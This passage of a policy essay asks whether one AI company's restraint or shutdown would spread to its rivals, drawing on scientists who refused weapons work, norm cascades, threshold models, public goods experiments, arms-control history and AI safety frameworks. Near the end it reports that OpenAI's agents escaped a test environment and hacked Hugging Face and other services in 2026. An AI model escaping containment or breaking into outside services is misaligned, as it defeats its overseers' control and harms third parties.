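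Bethe's record supports the case for staying in weapons work, since few people who refused it could match his influence. But staying meant helping to build a weapon that he had hoped would prove impossible, and that could kill far more people than the Hiroshima bomb. In 1995, the year Rotblat won the Nobel Peace Prize, Bethe called on scientists everywhere to stop working on nuclear weapons.

### Where their authority came from

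Refusing does not seem to have been the main source of influence, because Meitner and Wiener had less of it than we would then expect, and Bethe had more. Rotblat is the best test because the public knew about his expertise for thirty years before it knew why he had left. He was already influential during those years, which suggests that his authority did not depend on his leaving. His departure may have added to that authority after 1985, but mostly as an example to other scientists.

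Expertise mattered more, though it was not enough either. Franck and Szilard were as expert in June 1945, when the government ignored them, as they were that autumn, when Congress began to listen. By then the public had learned about the bomb and the scientists had organised. With both the bomb and missile defence, politicians listened to the experts once voters were worried. This fits the suggestion that a company's shutdown would persuade more people soon after a visible sign of danger.

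Refusal seems to have helped most when many experts refused together and explained why. The Göttingen scientists got a meeting with the chancellor within days, which eighteen physicists with an ordinary petition might not have managed. The SDI pledge showed that many scientists shared the same judgment, which one resignation could not have shown. But in both cases the people refusing were also experts and organisers, so it is hard to separate the effect of their refusal from that of their expertise and organising. Most of them also gave up little, since no one was asking the Germans to build a bomb and many of the Americans would never have applied for SDI money.

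We can't estimate how often refusal worked from these few cases, because we know about them only because they became famous. Other scientists probably turned down weapons work without anyone noticing, and counting them would make refusal look less effective. Staying may look more effective than it was for the same reason, since many people besides Bethe may have meant to speak up later and never did. Rotblat remembered colleagues at Los Alamos who planned to get involved only after the war, and he thought that most scientists there were content to let others decide how to use their work.

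A company could not shut down as quietly as Rotblat left, when he gave concern for his wife as his reason. A leading developer would also withdraw far more work from the field than any one of these scientists could. But Rotblat then had sixty years to study fallout, win over suspicious officials and organise meetings, and a company that has closed can do none of this. For its warning to have the kind of influence that Rotblat eventually had, some of its former staff will need to be paid to keep working on the problem.

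## When one firm's restraint spreads through an industry

Physicists who refused weapons work seem to have had the most effect when many refused together. Dickens hopes that one AI company's exit would make other companies take safety more seriously. That could happen if their engineers and executives came to think that a decent company doesn't build frontier models. In other industries and research fields, restraint has sometimes spread within days, though in some cases a competitor took the contract instead.

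### How norms spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in which norms spread among governments. First, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a norm, though many norms never get past this stage. If enough governments adopt it, a norm cascade follows, in which others rapidly copy them, often without much pressure from their own citizens. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop arguing about it, as few people now argue about whether women should vote.

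The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called people who campaign to change a norm "norm entrepreneurs". He thought they could succeed quickly because people often follow a norm they privately dislike, for fear of disapproval. Once somebody makes it easier to object, more people admit their own objections, and objecting becomes easier still. A developer's shutdown could change the AI industry's norms this way if many engineers have private doubts about their work, but it probably won't if most are untroubled.

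Between 1848 and 1930, twenty countries adopted women's suffrage, about a third of those that then existed. Another 48 or so adopted it in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on land mines also reached about a third of countries in May 1997, and more than 120 had accepted the treaty by the end of that year. Finnemore and Sikkink concluded that a norm rarely starts to cascade, or spread rapidly, before a third of countries have adopted it. Among five AI companies, that threshold would be two, but a pattern found in dozens of governments may not hold for so few companies.

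It also matters who adopts the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. The land mine treaty could spread without the United States because every country that joins still lays fewer mines. The political scientist Petrova even argues that opposition from great powers can help such a norm spread. But if one frontier AI developer could cause a catastrophe by itself, every frontier developer is critical to a norm against building frontier AI, and a cascade that misses the most reckless one might achieve little.

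Norms spread more easily when they are clear and when they protect innocent people from bodily harm that has an obvious cause. A norm against building frontier AI would protect innocent people, but experts disagree about whether the harm will happen at all. The frontier also moves, so a company could dispute whether it was still building frontier AI.

One sign that a norm exists is that people who break it feel they have to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the US government, which explained why it still needed land mines in Korea. AI companies also explain why they keep building, so there may already be a weak norm that building needs an excuse. But many people accept the excuse that a rival would do it anyway, and a shutdown would have to make that excuse less acceptable.

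Somebody also has to keep promoting the norm. After governments signed the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped them teach the rules to soldiers and publicised violations.

### Five firms with different thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed why it is so hard to predict whether anyone will follow. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting exceed the costs for that person. In his example, a hundred people are standing in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will riot if one other person does, one if two others do, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all hundred are rioting. But if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot.

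The same thing can happen with five AI companies that are deciding whether to stop:

| Company | Others that must stop first, in industry 1 | Others that must stop first, in industry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 |

In industry 1, A stops, so B stops, and then C, D and E follow. In industry 2, A stops and nobody else does, because B and C are each waiting for two companies to stop first. The industries are almost identical, but a journalist would probably report that the first had changed its mind and the second had dismissed A's concerns. Granovetter warned against such conclusions. If a company closed and nobody followed, this would not show that its rivals were indifferent, since they might follow if just one more company stopped.

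Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that cascades depend less on small gaps like this one when people's behavior is slightly random. Suppose that in industry 2, B stops for an unrelated reason, such as an accident. Two companies have now stopped, so C joins them, followed by D and E. Enough others have then stopped for B to stay stopped after dealing with the accident. This can only happen if A is still holding back when B stops, which is a reason for a first mover to be patient.

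Restraint can also unravel because of thresholds. Suppose all five companies in industry 1 have promised to hold back, and A changes its mind. E wanted four others and now has three, so it resumes. D wanted three and now has two, so it resumes too, followed by C and B. A company that closes for good can't set off this collapse by changing its mind, which is an advantage over a pause or a promise.

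The model fits companies less well than rioters. Each new rioter makes it safer for others to join, because the police can't arrest everyone, but each company that leaves a market can make it more profitable for the rest to stay. If five companies share $100 billion of business equally, the first to stop gives up $20 billion. The next gives up $25 billion, and the last gives up the whole $100 billion. For a cascade to continue, pressure from staff, the public or governments has to grow faster than the profits from staying. A new company could also end the cascade, since E will not stop while any rival is still building.

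### A committed minority

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a minority has to be to overturn an established norm (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players proposed a name at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to propose the same alternative name in every round.

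In the five groups where this minority was smaller than 25%, the largest being 21%, it failed. On average, only 6% of the other players in those groups were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where the minority made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted the new name. Two groups got opposite results although their minorities differed by a single person.

These results fit the idea of a tipping point, but Centola and colleagues caution that 25% is not a universal figure. Their players also had an unusually easy choice, since they benefited only from matching a partner, whichever name they used. Once enough people used the new name, players did better by switching. A frontier developer gives up revenue by stopping, and it could earn even more by continuing after its rivals have stopped. It would need a reason to stop besides matching them.

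The minority succeeded partly by taking part in round after round. A company that has shut down can't do that, although its former employees can. Engineers in different companies meet, change jobs and care what their colleagues think, so they are more like the players than their employers are. But far fewer than a quarter of the staff at any of the companies counted signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, even though it called for much less than a halt.

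### Moratoria among researchers

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The other would insert genes from animal viruses, some of which might cause cancer. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed one of the main techniques, so the group was asking colleagues to hold back from experiments that its own members were also giving up.

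As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the moratorium. In February 1975, only months after it began, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for more hazardous experiments. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines for the research it funded. The NIH later relaxed the guidelines as fears subsided, but scientists continued to contain risky experiments long after the moratorium ended.

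The scientists had several advantages that AI companies lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public money that the NIH could withhold. There was hardly any business for a rival to take, since Genentech, the company that did most to commercialise the technique, was not founded until 1976. Everyone also expected the pause to be short. Researchers who waited gave up a few months' lead and could spend the time on other work.

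Work towards mirror bacteria is a more recent example. The molecules in living things can have left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of most of them. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread largely unchecked. They argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria without strong new evidence that they were safe. Some of the scientists had been trying to make mirror cells themselves, and one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up that work.

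The scientists' decision to abandon work toward mirror bacteria comes closer to abstention than the 1974 moratorium does, because they were not planning to resume. Other researchers and funders have supported them, and nobody has publicly taken over the work. But mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away in 2024, and nobody was making money from them. Researchers could also keep studying individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The norm hasn't yet been tested on a laboratory that could make the bacteria within a year and had a customer for them.

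### Companies that gave up a product

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is a famous example of a company leaving a dangerous business. CFCs were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health. It then opposed most regulation for about a decade. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify a rapid phase-out. On 24 March, after a scientific panel organised by NASA had reported new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

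Other large producers soon made similar announcements, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs almost everywhere, a ban that has largely held. But DuPont acted after governments had agreed to cut production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, so rivals in member countries couldn't expand freely to serve its customers. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and it expected to sell substitutes. An AI company that closed would have no substitute to sell, and its rivals would face no similar limit on expansion.

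Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. DuPont kept a similar promise, but it judged the evidence for itself and took thirteen years to be convinced.

Restraint spread much faster among companies that sold facial recognition to the police. After a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, protesters across the United States demanded changes to policing. Critics were already objecting that the software was less accurate for people with darker skin. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and the next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law.

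After IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales of their own systems to the police. IBM had little of this business to lose, and Amazon and Microsoft made most of their money elsewhere. The restraint did not spread to specialist companies such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, which kept selling to the police. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely, but Congress passed no national law, and police forces went on using the technology. In 2023 reporters found that IBM had agreed to build a biometric system for the British government that included face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its promise, which covered only general-purpose systems.

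Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, did not spread far through the industry. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, and some resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Microsoft and Amazon publicly reaffirmed that they would work with the armed forces. Palantir became a leading contractor on Maven, which grew into a much larger programme.

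Google kept its weapons principle for almost seven years, then dropped it in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The employees' protest had changed Google's conduct for those years, but it did not change what the Pentagon could buy. Google eventually adopted the reasoning of the companies that had never stopped working with the Pentagon.

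### Joining without changing

Even when every company in an industry adopts a standard, their conduct may not change. The American chemical industry had a serious reputation problem after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, and required every member to join. The codes listed more than a hundred management practices but did not require companies to cut pollution by any set amount, and each company assessed its own progress.

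King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the association's members with other chemical companies. Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong, as were those that polluted more than others of their size and type. Pollution fell by nearly half across the industry during the study period, but members did not improve faster than non-members. In some analyses members improved more slowly, though this result was no longer statistically significant after accounting for lasting differences between companies. The association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the standard.

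Members might also have looked worse because they reported their pollution more honestly, or because the companies that joined had harder problems to solve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for differences in who joined, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They criticised King and Lenox's method but reached much the same conclusion, that members' plants did not cut their pollution relative to output any more than comparable plants did. In several analyses, joining raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%, about as much as the average plant cut it in a year.

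Responsible Care required no outside checks before 2002. The American nuclear industry had a stricter arrangement, in which an industry body inspected plants. According to King and Lenox, that body twice gave its findings to the government regulator, which ordered one plant to shut down.

### How AI safety frameworks spread

AI companies have copied one another's safety frameworks, their policies for handling dangerous models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to test their models for severe risks and put safeguards in place, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such frameworks. By late 2025 at least twelve developers had frameworks, but METR's *Frontier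 AI Safety Policies* still listed six companies that had made the Seoul commitment without publishing one, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.

The companies copied a basic structure that Karnofsky, who had helped develop it, called an if-then commitment in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards, and it delays the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try out such rules and that governments would later enforce the ones that worked.

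The copies were looser in places. In its first framework, OpenAI said it would not release a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, or develop one further if its risk was still "critical". Google DeepMind named dangerous capabilities but left the matching safeguards to be decided case by case. If the safeguards weren't ready, it could put a model on hold or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Later policies varied more. An updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that NVIDIA and Cohere put more weight on risks in particular uses than on catastrophes.

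*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. This weakens the argument for a race to the top, because at least one company already followed each of those practices, yet the others had copied the idea of having a framework much more readily than its most demanding parts.

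Some companies then weakened their original commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge ten months later, also citing competition. Both changes resemble the unravelling in industry 1, where each company's restraint depends on the others'. They also make the standard harder to copy, because it keeps changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

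The frameworks are still worth more than Responsible Care was in its early years if governments can hold companies to them. Under California's SB 53, for example, a regulator can punish a false statement about a developer's safety plan even when it can't require a better plan. Legislators would have been unlikely to make such plans compulsory so soon if no company had published a framework first. This is probably the clearest case of one AI company's voluntary step becoming an obligation for others, and the company took that step while it was still building frontier AI.

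### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the US Department of War wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already sold the department the model for classified work but refused to remove two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Its largest rivals could easily supply a model without those restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it didn't, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

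OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks that night. Altman said it included the same two restrictions. Critics said the contract still let the government do whatever the law allowed. Within days, Altman admitted he had rushed the deal, and OpenAI added stronger wording about surveillance. xAI had already accepted the department's terms. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures, though the litigation continued.

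No major rival turned down the work, so Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the department could buy. It may have affected the terms, because OpenAI was more likely to strengthen its contract when people were comparing it with Anthropic's position. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI also signed a letter supporting the two restrictions. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, Altman's claim to share these limits suggests the norm had some force, since he evidently thought his company needed to be seen to respect it.

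Consumers reacted too, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. This may have made up for some of the lost business, but a company that closed could not count on the same reward, because it would have nothing left to sell. The government's response could also have discouraged others from following, since a rival that watched Anthropic lose its federal customers might reasonably raise its own threshold for taking a similar stand.

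### When others follow and when they take the business

Whether restraint lasts seems to depend heavily on who else can do the work. Berg's group and the mirror-life scientists included many of the few people with the necessary skills, whereas the Pentagon and the police could buy from companies already in the market. Frontier AI is closer to the second case because several developers are only months apart. But its engineers are harder to replace than its companies, so a refusal that spread among them would be harder to get around than one that stopped with their employer.

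Whether restraint spreads also depends on demand, because customers who still want a product will pay another firm to make it unless they have an acceptable alternative. DuPont's customers did not much care which chemical cooled their refrigerators. Many people who use AI might be content with today's models, but governments and companies that want an advantage over their rivals will want better ones. That makes a norm against training better models harder to sustain than a norm against a single dangerous use.

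The cascades that lasted also had an authority that could restrain people who didn't share the norm. The NIH could withhold grants, and the Montreal Protocol limited production. Responsible Care had no comparable sanction, and nobody could stop specialist companies from selling facial recognition where the law allowed it. If an AI company exits, moral pressure alone is unlikely to hold back its rivals for long, especially those in other countries. The exit could still matter if it helped bring about a law.

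Norms can help restraint spread even before they are strong enough to work by themselves. Once DuPont had decided to leave the CFC business, it had a strong reason to want a rule that made its competitors leave too. A developer that froze its models would have a similar reason to lobby for a limit on everyone, and unlike one that closed, it would still have money and customers while it lobbied.

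## Whether rivals return unilateral restraint

Norms can take years to change, but rivals can return restraint without sharing a norm. They may hold back because the other side's restraint makes their own safer, or because they expect that restraint to continue only if they reciprocate. Economists have studied this behavior in laboratory experiments with small sums of money, and governments have given up weapons in the hope that rivals would respond with restraint.

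### Giving first

The usual experiment is a public goods game, in which a group does best if everyone gives but each player does better by keeping. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, used a typical version. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a player who gives *g* tokens ends up with

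20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the total that all four gave).

Each player gets 32 if everyone gives everything and 20 if nobody gives. A player who gives everything while the others give nothing gets 8, and the others get 28 each. To test leading by example, the experimenters choose one player at random to give first and show the amount to the other three before they decide, though a purely selfish follower would still give nothing.

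Most followers are less selfish than that. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) pooled the individual decisions from 14 of these experiments. Players gave an average of 37.9% of their tokens when everyone decided at once and 50.7% when someone went first, with leaders giving 59.6% and followers 47.8%. In the 11 experiments that tried both arrangements, having a leader raised giving by about 11 percentage points after adjusting for differences between experiments. A second meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), found that followers gave about 79% of what the leader gave.

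Leaders therefore earn less than their followers. Eichenseer found that they still usually do no worse than the average player in a group without a leader, because they share in whatever the followers add. The owners of an AI company that shut down would get only a safer world in return, which they would share with everyone else.

These averages include groups in which the leader's example failed. Gächter and Renner had 24 groups of students play ten rounds, half of them with a leader. Followers gave 1.63 tokens less than their leaders on average, and the leaders cut back as the game went on. Groups with a leader ended up giving 9.64 tokens per player, compared with 10.24 in groups without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

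Gächter and Renner also asked players what they expected the others to give. In the first round, followers had only the leader's example to go by, and their expectations tracked it closely. After that, the other followers' behavior influenced their expectations more than the leader's did. An extra token from the leader raised a follower's estimate of what the other followers would give by 0.37 tokens, while an extra token from those followers in the previous round raised it by 0.52. A leader who started badly had trouble making up for it later. AI developers have watched each other race, so one company's decision to stop would have to outweigh years of earlier evidence.

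Leaders also seem to matter less in larger groups. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply that a leader adds about 17 percentage points in a group of three, 11 in a group of four and nothing in a group of six, although only two of the experiments used groups of six. An industry with five leading companies may be too large for one company's example to have much effect.

Companies also disagree about how much they would gain from general restraint. Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, gave two members of each four-person group twice the return from a shared project that the other two received. Leading by example had only a small effect, partly because players had different ideas of a fair contribution. When a high-return player led, the two low-return followers gave less than the high-return follower. Similarly, a company that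 doubts AI could cause extinction may think the companies that worry about extinction should be the ones to show restraint.

The size of the sacrifice matters too. Yu and Kocher point to experiments in which followers took less notice of leaders who could set an example at no cost or who were well paid for leading. This is encouraging for a company that gives up a great deal. But the students in Gächter and Renner's experiment earned about €6 each, and people who match a gift of a few cents might not match one worth billions.

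### When one side's restraint lets others do less

A rival can also respond to restraint by restraining itself less. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied what happens when one country cuts its pollution more than its own interest requires, perhaps to set a good example. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, explains that the first cuts prevent the worst damage, so each further cut is worth less than the one before. When one country cuts more, the other therefore gains less from further cuts and makes fewer of them.

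Suppose two countries acting selfishly would each cut 4 million tonnes of emissions, and each cuts half a tonne less for every extra tonne the other cuts. If the first raises its cuts to 6 million tonnes, the second reduces its own to 3 million. Total cuts rise by only 1 million tonnes, from 8 million to 9 million, because the second country's response offsets half of the first's extra cuts.

The first country's early cuts can increase total pollution if the countries negotiate later. Suppose they would have agreed to cut 10 million tonnes each, 6 million more than each would have cut anyway. The first country has now made some of its cuts without getting anything in return and has only 4 million tonnes left to offer. If the second matches that by adding 4 million to its own cuts, it cuts 7 million, and the total is 17 million instead of the 20 million they would have cut if the first country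 had waited. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmentalists to press their government to cut alone.

Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter had a similar worry about the American ban on most spray cans containing CFCs in the late 1970s. They estimated that the ban cut the US share of world emissions from about 50% to roughly 20%, and warned that it had let other countries free-ride and might have seriously weakened America's bargaining position. In 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs anyway. But the United States had kept using them in refrigerators and other products, so it still had something to bargain with, unlike a company that has closed.

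The first half of Hoel's argument applies less well to AI. If any developer could cause a catastrophe by itself, one company's exit doesn't make another's restraint less valuable. Suppose two developers each run an independent 10% risk of killing everyone. By stopping, the second can raise the chance of survival from 81% to 90% if the first is still building, or from 90% to 100% if the first has already stopped. The first developer's exit therefore slightly increases the safety benefit of the second's stopping, though it also increases the business the second would give up. The bargaining half of the argument applies much better.

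Brandt offers a more hopeful possibility, that a unilateral pollution cut gives other countries useful information. If one country discovers that cutting pollution is cheap, and costs are similar everywhere, a large enough cut is a costly signal to the others that theirs would be cheap too. An AI developer that paused for six months and kept most of its customers would likewise show its rivals that a pause was affordable, but if it closed, they would see that restraint had put it out of business. Schwerhoff and colleagues' 2018 review, *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, discusses other ways to bring followers along, such as making clean technology cheaper.

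Brandt also pointed out that the country that acts alone is likely to be the one that most overestimated how others would respond, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. If five boards considered closing their companies, the one that did so would probably be the most optimistic about how its rivals would respond.

### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. The eight who met, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, all advised against it but disagreed about what to do instead.

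The six in the majority wrote that the United States should never produce such a weapon. They hoped this restraint could set limits on war "by example". They asked for no Soviet promise in return, and argued that an American bomb programme wouldn't deter a Soviet one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. Their proposal is closer to conditional restraint than the majority's, which resembles abstention.

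President Truman rejected the advice in January 1950, so nobody found out how Stalin would have responded to American restraint. Andrei Sakharov, who had joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948, wrote in his memoirs four decades later that he believed Soviet leaders would have seen it as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have continued their own programme either way. Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950 and had no say in Stalin's decisions, but he knew the programme from the inside. He had also since become a critic of the arms race, so he had little reason to excuse it.

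His judgement is a serious objection to the majority's hope of leading by example. It is less of a problem for Fermi and Rabi, who had planned for the possibility that the Soviet Union would refuse or cheat. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on American bombs, later argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up safely, because its atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. An AI developer that stops has no equivalent protection, and catching up becomes harder the longer it waits.

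### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. He gave up little, since the weapons added hardly anything to America's nuclear deterrent and were cheap enough that poorer countries might copy them.

Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet government had wanted any ban to cover chemical weapons as well, but it dropped this demand in 1971, and countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention the following year. It looked as if the Soviet Union had reciprocated American restraint.

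But the convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

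Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat before moving to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. They assumed the Americans were hiding their own programme more carefully. If his account is right, the renunciation failed to convince the people best placed to reciprocate. It helped to establish a norm that most countries seem to have respected, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, the most important rival.

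### The test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said the pause would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined it. The United States did not join, and carried out more than twenty tests during the pause. Gorbachev still extended it several times before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

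Reagan's officials said they needed tests to keep existing weapons reliable and to develop new ones. They also suspected that the Soviet Union had stopped only after completing its own round of tests, and they doubted that anyone could verify a ban. Gorbachev partly addressed the last objection in 1986, when he let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, put seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The United States kept testing, which suggests that doubts about verification were not its main reason for refusing to stop.

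The moratorium had more effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, though it backed down before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. Congress did impose a nine-month pause in 1992, after Gorbachev had announced a second moratorium. By then the Cold War was over, so the first moratorium doesn't deserve much of the credit. Still, a company hoping to influence its rivals might, like Gorbachev, get a response from their legislators first.

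### The 1991 initiatives

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for it to agree. Eight days later Gorbachev announced a list of measures that closely resembled Bush's, along with the second moratorium on nuclear tests.

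The two governments withdrew thousands of weapons far faster than they could have negotiated a treaty. But nobody inspected the results, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises. Even so, this is by far the clearest success of the four cases.

### Why one offer worked

The 1991 offer succeeded even though it was harder to verify than Gorbachev's first moratorium. Seismometers can detect test explosions, but not warheads in a storehouse. Verification mattered more to whether a rival's reply was honest, as the biological weapons treaty showed. If an AI developer shut down, a rival could likewise announce a pause and keep training in private.

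The ability to resume also does not explain why some rivals reciprocated and others did not, since it was available in all four cases. It made going first less dangerous but did not guarantee that the rival would reciprocate. Gorbachev's threat to restart nuclear testing had little effect because Reagan's officials preferred a world in which both countries tested to one in which neither did. Such a threat works in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, but not against a rival that prefers the race.

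The largest difference was what the rivals wanted. By September 1991 Soviet leaders had survived a coup attempt and feared losing control of nuclear weapons as the republics broke away. Bush had little use for short-range missiles in Germany that could hit only countries that were no longer enemies. Both sides wanted to be rid of the same weapons, and one of them had to move first. Stalin, by contrast, probably wanted the hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did.

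None of these four famous cases offers much support for the idea that restraint changes what a determined rival wants. They suggest that restraint works best on a rival that already wants to stop but needs a reason to think it can stop safely. Four cases can't establish a rule, though, and governments fear military defeat in a way that companies don't. To judge whether AI companies want to stop and only need to know it is safe, how they responded to each other's pauses in 2026 is a better test than their statements.

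### Restraint that nobody can withdraw

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rival states to begin disarming without trusting each other. One side announces a small unilateral step, carries it out and invites the other to reciprocate. If the other side reciprocates, the first takes a larger step, and if the other side takes advantage, the first responds firmly but in proportion. The first side keeps enough weapons throughout to defend itself.

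A company could follow this plan by pausing and extending the pause only if its rivals stop too. A company that shuts down for good makes its largest move first, and can then neither reward a rival that slows down nor punish one that speeds up. In laboratory experiments, leaders had more influence when they could reward or punish others. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Levati, Güth and others, 2007) found that leaders raised contributions most when they could exclude other players.

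Permanence would still help to reassure a rival that suspects a trap, as Sakharov thought Stalin's government would have suspected. A developer could get some of this benefit without closing, by giving up something it can't easily recover while keeping the ability to respond. It might delete a finished model and offer to delay training the next one as long as its rivals hold back. Bush similarly ordered many warheads destroyed and others stored in case of a future crisis.

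## What happened when AI developers held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back several times in 2026, but neither followed Osgood's plan. Each said it would resume once it was satisfied with its own safeguards, and neither offered to wait longer if a rival waited too. Rivals could therefore copy a pause but had no way to prolong it. These pauses are weak evidence about whether restraint spreads by example, and even weaker evidence about whether companies would hold back in exchange for rivals doing the same. Because they were only pauses, they also provide little evidence about what would happen if a developer closed.

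### What the companies stopped

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August but went ahead with smaller ones before then.

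OpenAI was also cautious because its new model, Astra, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance. On 7 August, the company said it would slow the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. (Anthropic's earlier delay of Mythos concerned a finished model.) By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had confirmed that the model was as capable as the company feared. OpenAI still judged its new safeguards good enough for a release, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a group of testers.

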